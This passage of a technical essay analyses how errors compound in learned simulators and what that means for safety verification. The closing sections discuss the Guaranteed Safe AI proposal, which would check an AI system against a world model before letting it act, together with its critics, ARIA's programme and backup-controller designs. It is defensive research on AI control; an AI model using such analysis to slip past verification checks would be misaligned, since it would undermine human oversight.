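This limit is useful only if few runs end up close to the boundary. Suppose the cart moves to 0.9x + 0.1w, where w depends on the wind and stays the same throughout a run but varies between runs. The simulator again adds 0.0001. The real cart fails if w is above 1, the simulated cart fails if w is above 0.999, and the simulated cart reaches the margin if w is above 0.998. If w is normally distributed, we get:

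| Mean of w | Standard deviation | Real failure probability | Simulated failure probability | Upper limit with margin 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.00135 | 0.00139 | 0.00144 |
| 0.9985 | 0.0005 | 0.00135 | 0.159 | 0.841 |

Riccardi and colleagues assume that the noise has a probability density, so the next state has probability 0 of lying exactly on a boundary. To put a numerical bound on the effect of a displacement, we also need the probability that a run comes within m of the boundary.

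The margin works here because the simulator's error is 0.0001 at every step of every run. A Wasserstein error of 0.0001 limits only the average error, so the real system could usually agree with the simulator but jump a distance of 1 with probability 0.0001 per step. Such a jump can be a leak to failure, so a small Wasserstein distance doesn't rule out leaks. If K is at most 1, the distance between the real and simulated states grows by at most e per step on average. A version of Markov's inequality for whole runs then bounds the probability that they are ever m or more apart by He/m, which grows linearly with the horizon, like the coupling bound.

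If K is above 1, the displacement soon exceeds any reasonable margin. With K = 1.1, a margin of 0.05 and an error of at most 0.001 at every step, the guarantee lasts for 18 steps. Making the simulator a thousand times more accurate extends the guarantee only to 89 steps.

### Accumulation or the wrong training loss

Luo and colleagues say that errors compound because the simulator's predictions become its next inputs. One remedy they describe is a model that predicts several steps at once, so it doesn't reuse its predictions within those steps. But the state several steps ahead can be harder to predict, so each prediction may be less accurate.

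Jiang doubts that error accumulation explains the bad reputation of learned simulators. Model-free methods, which learn values or policies without predicting states, also accumulate errors. When the methods are used to choose a policy, the error bounds for popular model-free methods grow quadratically with 1/(1 − γ), while those for learned models grow linearly. He suggests, as "one possible explanation", that practical training doesn't control the one-step error that the theory assumes to be small. Maximum-likelihood training makes the total-variation error small, given enough data and a class of models that includes the true one. Many deep-learning simulators instead predict a single next state and minimize its squared distance from the observed one.

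Suppose a robot avoids a pillar at position 0 by moving to −1 or +1 with equal probability. A simulator that makes a single prediction to minimize average squared error will predict 0, which is inside the pillar. It will therefore always predict a crash after one step, however much data we collect, even though the real robot never crashes. Jiang cites a 2017 study by Talvitie in which models of raw pixels generated images that the real system could never produce. The training data contain no such images, so they don't determine what the simulator should predict after one.

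Maximum likelihood doesn't help if the class of models is wrong. A normal distribution fitted to the robot's moves has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the pillar extends from −0.25 to 0.25, about 20 percent of simulated moves hit it. Luo and colleagues list a 2019 model by Janner and colleagues among those that predict a normal distribution, and also cite the study as one that kept rollouts to fewer than ten steps. Short rollouts are therefore a precaution for models that predict a normal distribution as well as for those trained on squared error.

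Lee and colleagues construct a similar failure. A model has to predict both whether a program succeeds and ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries in the program's log, but it can use only one probability for all eleven. The irrelevant entries dominate the fit. A program that succeeds with probability 0.8 gets a fitted probability of 0.16, and one that succeeds with probability 0.3 gets 0.85, so the model always ranks the worse program higher.

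These examples support Jiang's argument that one-step training can fail by itself. But errors also accumulate. With K = 1.1, a displacement of 0.001 per step can grow to 138 in 100 steps. A better training loss can reduce the 0.001 but not the real system's K. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of error measure. In a deterministic system, the total-variation error is already 1 after the first step, so it doesn't reflect the later growth in displacement.

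We can often separate the two causes in a particular simulator by predicting one step from real states. If many of the predicted states are impossible, the cause is the loss or the class of models. If the predictions are realistic and accurate but long rollouts drift away, the main cause is probably the growth in displacement.

Jiang also explains why squared-error training sometimes works. If the value of a state changes by at most L per unit of distance, an error of distance e in the predicted next state changes the value by at most Le. Assuming such an L is often reasonable for rewards, but no finite L exists for the cart's failure probability because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, although noise can smooth out such a jump.

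### Measuring rollout error

Some recent studies of language models measure the accuracy of decisions based on their predictions. Lee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned about how two machine-learning programs would run and then picked the better one. They were right 58.8 and 61.5 percent of the time, respectively, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Lee and colleagues trained a smaller model to choose without predicting the run. It was right for 79.4 percent of 12,438 pairs, and for 71.5 percent of pairs in which it had seen neither program during training. But it had trained on 5,000 pairs from the same 26 tasks, which may account for much of its advantage. These percentages aren't tied to a horizon in steps, so we can't use them in a bound on rollout error.

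Safety verification should measure the fraction of complete runs in which the real and simulated states ever differ by more than the margin. The average error at one step is not enough. If the average displacement at step 100 is 0.001, up to 2 percent of runs could still exceed a margin of 0.05 at that step, and others could have exceeded it earlier.

If 3,000 complete runs all stay within the margin, we can be 95 percent confident that at most one run in a thousand leaves it. This measurement includes every cause of compounding, but it applies only to the tested policy and starting conditions. If we can safely run that policy 3,000 times in the real system, we can count failures directly and get about the same accuracy without a simulator.

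### Verifying an AI system against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an AI system's behaviour against a world model before allowing it to act. Formally, the world model gives a set of possible probability distributions for each state and action, much like an interval MDP. A safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model, and a verifier computes or bounds this number. The specification can be a limit on a reachability probability. The paper ranks world models from level 0 (none) to level 5 (a proof that covers all possible worlds), and puts a trained black-box simulator at level 1.

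A footnote covers how errors compound over a finite horizon. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This follows from the same coupling bound, which also shows that if the policy fails in the model with probability f, the real failure probability is at most f + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

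For continuous states, it makes more sense to call a model wrong only if the set of outcomes it predicts excludes what really happens than to call it wrong for being slightly inaccurate, since a deterministic simulator almost always is. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, makes a similar point. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value.

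Such a model still has to allow for growing displacement. If K is 1.1 and the model allows an error of 0.001 at each step, its predicted range extends 138 in each direction after 100 steps. This range is correct but too wide to be useful. It is still safer than a precise but false prediction, because a verifier using it would not approve the policy.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that chaotic dynamics may make a sufficiently accurate world model impossible. One of their replies is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Another is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The second reply is less convincing, because an agent can observe the results of its actions and correct its course without predicting far ahead. The agent also needs only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee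 has to cover every way the system could fail.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that guarantees would need detailed data about initial conditions and would at best cover short periods. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world. The defence's reply to Dickson is that a model that allows for uncertainty doesn't need complete initial data. How much this helps depends on K. An initial measurement error of 0.001 can grow to 13.8 after 100 steps if K is 1.1, but almost disappears if K is 0.9.

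The proposal's supporters also accept short horizons. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again, shut down or enter a safe mode. The defence describes a two-controller design in which the verifier checks only that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety. This check can cover as few as two steps.

Frequent checks limit how much displacement grows, because each one can start from a new measurement of the real state. With K = 1.1, an error of 0.001 per step grows only to 0.0021 in two steps. But the risk of rare surprises still adds up across checks, as it does when we certify a system one day at a time. The backup controller needs its own proof of long-term safety.

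The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach. Citing rapid progress in frontier AI, ARIA (2025) announced that its programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and instead broaden its verification tools. In the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using such gatekeepers has become less likely. The planned tools cover continuous states and several kinds of uncertainty. A specification could set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

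Ammann's examples of safety certificates include reach-avoid supermartingales, which can give a guarantee without a time limit. Such a certificate is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every failure state, and doesn't rise on average until the run reaches a safe target. The probability of failing before reaching the target is then at most V at the starting state. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, a Wasserstein error of e changes its average next value by at most Le. So if V falls on average by at least Le per step in the simulator, it doesn't rise on average in the real system, and the same bound holds there.

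For example, suppose the simulator moves from x to 0.9x, failure occurs at a distance of 1 or more from 0, and the safe target is every point within 0.01 of 0. Outside the target, the function V = |x| falls by at least 0.001 per step. If e is at most 0.001, a real system that starts at 0.05 fails before reaching the target with probability at most 0.05, even if it occasionally makes large jumps. Errors don't accumulate with the horizon because the simulator's progress towards the target at least offsets them at every step.

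### An error budget for 10,000 steps

Suppose we can tolerate a failure probability of 0.001 over 10,000 steps. To guarantee this in the worst case, the row error must be at most 10⁻⁷, even if the failure probability under the model is zero. If that probability is 0.0005, only half the tolerance is left for model error, and the row error must be at most 5 × 10⁻⁸.

To show that an unobserved event has a probability below 10⁻⁷ in a given state, we need about 30 million observations of that state. Using the training loss to check this is no easier, because Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation using KL divergence, guarantees a row error of 10⁻⁷ only if the KL divergence is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. That is far too small to measure on an ordinary test set.

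Other knowledge can relax the requirement:

| What else we know | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| The model's expected absorption time is at most 100 steps, and every state it treats as permanently safe really is | Row error of 10⁻⁵ |
| The support is correct, there are 50 transient states, and the model's probability of ever failing is 0.0005 | Every transition probability within about 0.7 percent |
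| K = 0.9, and simulated runs stay more than 0.01 from failure | Displacement of at most 0.001 at every step |
| K = 1.1, with the same margin | Displacement of at most about 10⁻⁴¹⁷ at every step |
| K = 1.1, with the same margin, but we restart the simulator from the measured state every 10 steps | Displacement of at most 0.0006 at every step |
| K is at most 1, with the same margin, but we know only the Wasserstein error | Wasserstein error of 10⁻⁹ |

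The row with restarts assumes exact measurements. A measurement error of 0.001 could grow to 0.0026 within 10 steps and use up a quarter of the margin. Before each block of 10 steps, we would also have to check that the simulated run stays clear of failure, and have a safe alternative if it doesn't.

The displacement limits of 0.001 and 0.0006 are much larger than 10⁻⁷, but the displacement must never exceed them. Data alone can show only that larger displacements are rare, so a strict limit has to come from knowledge of the system, such as the greatest force a motor can exert.
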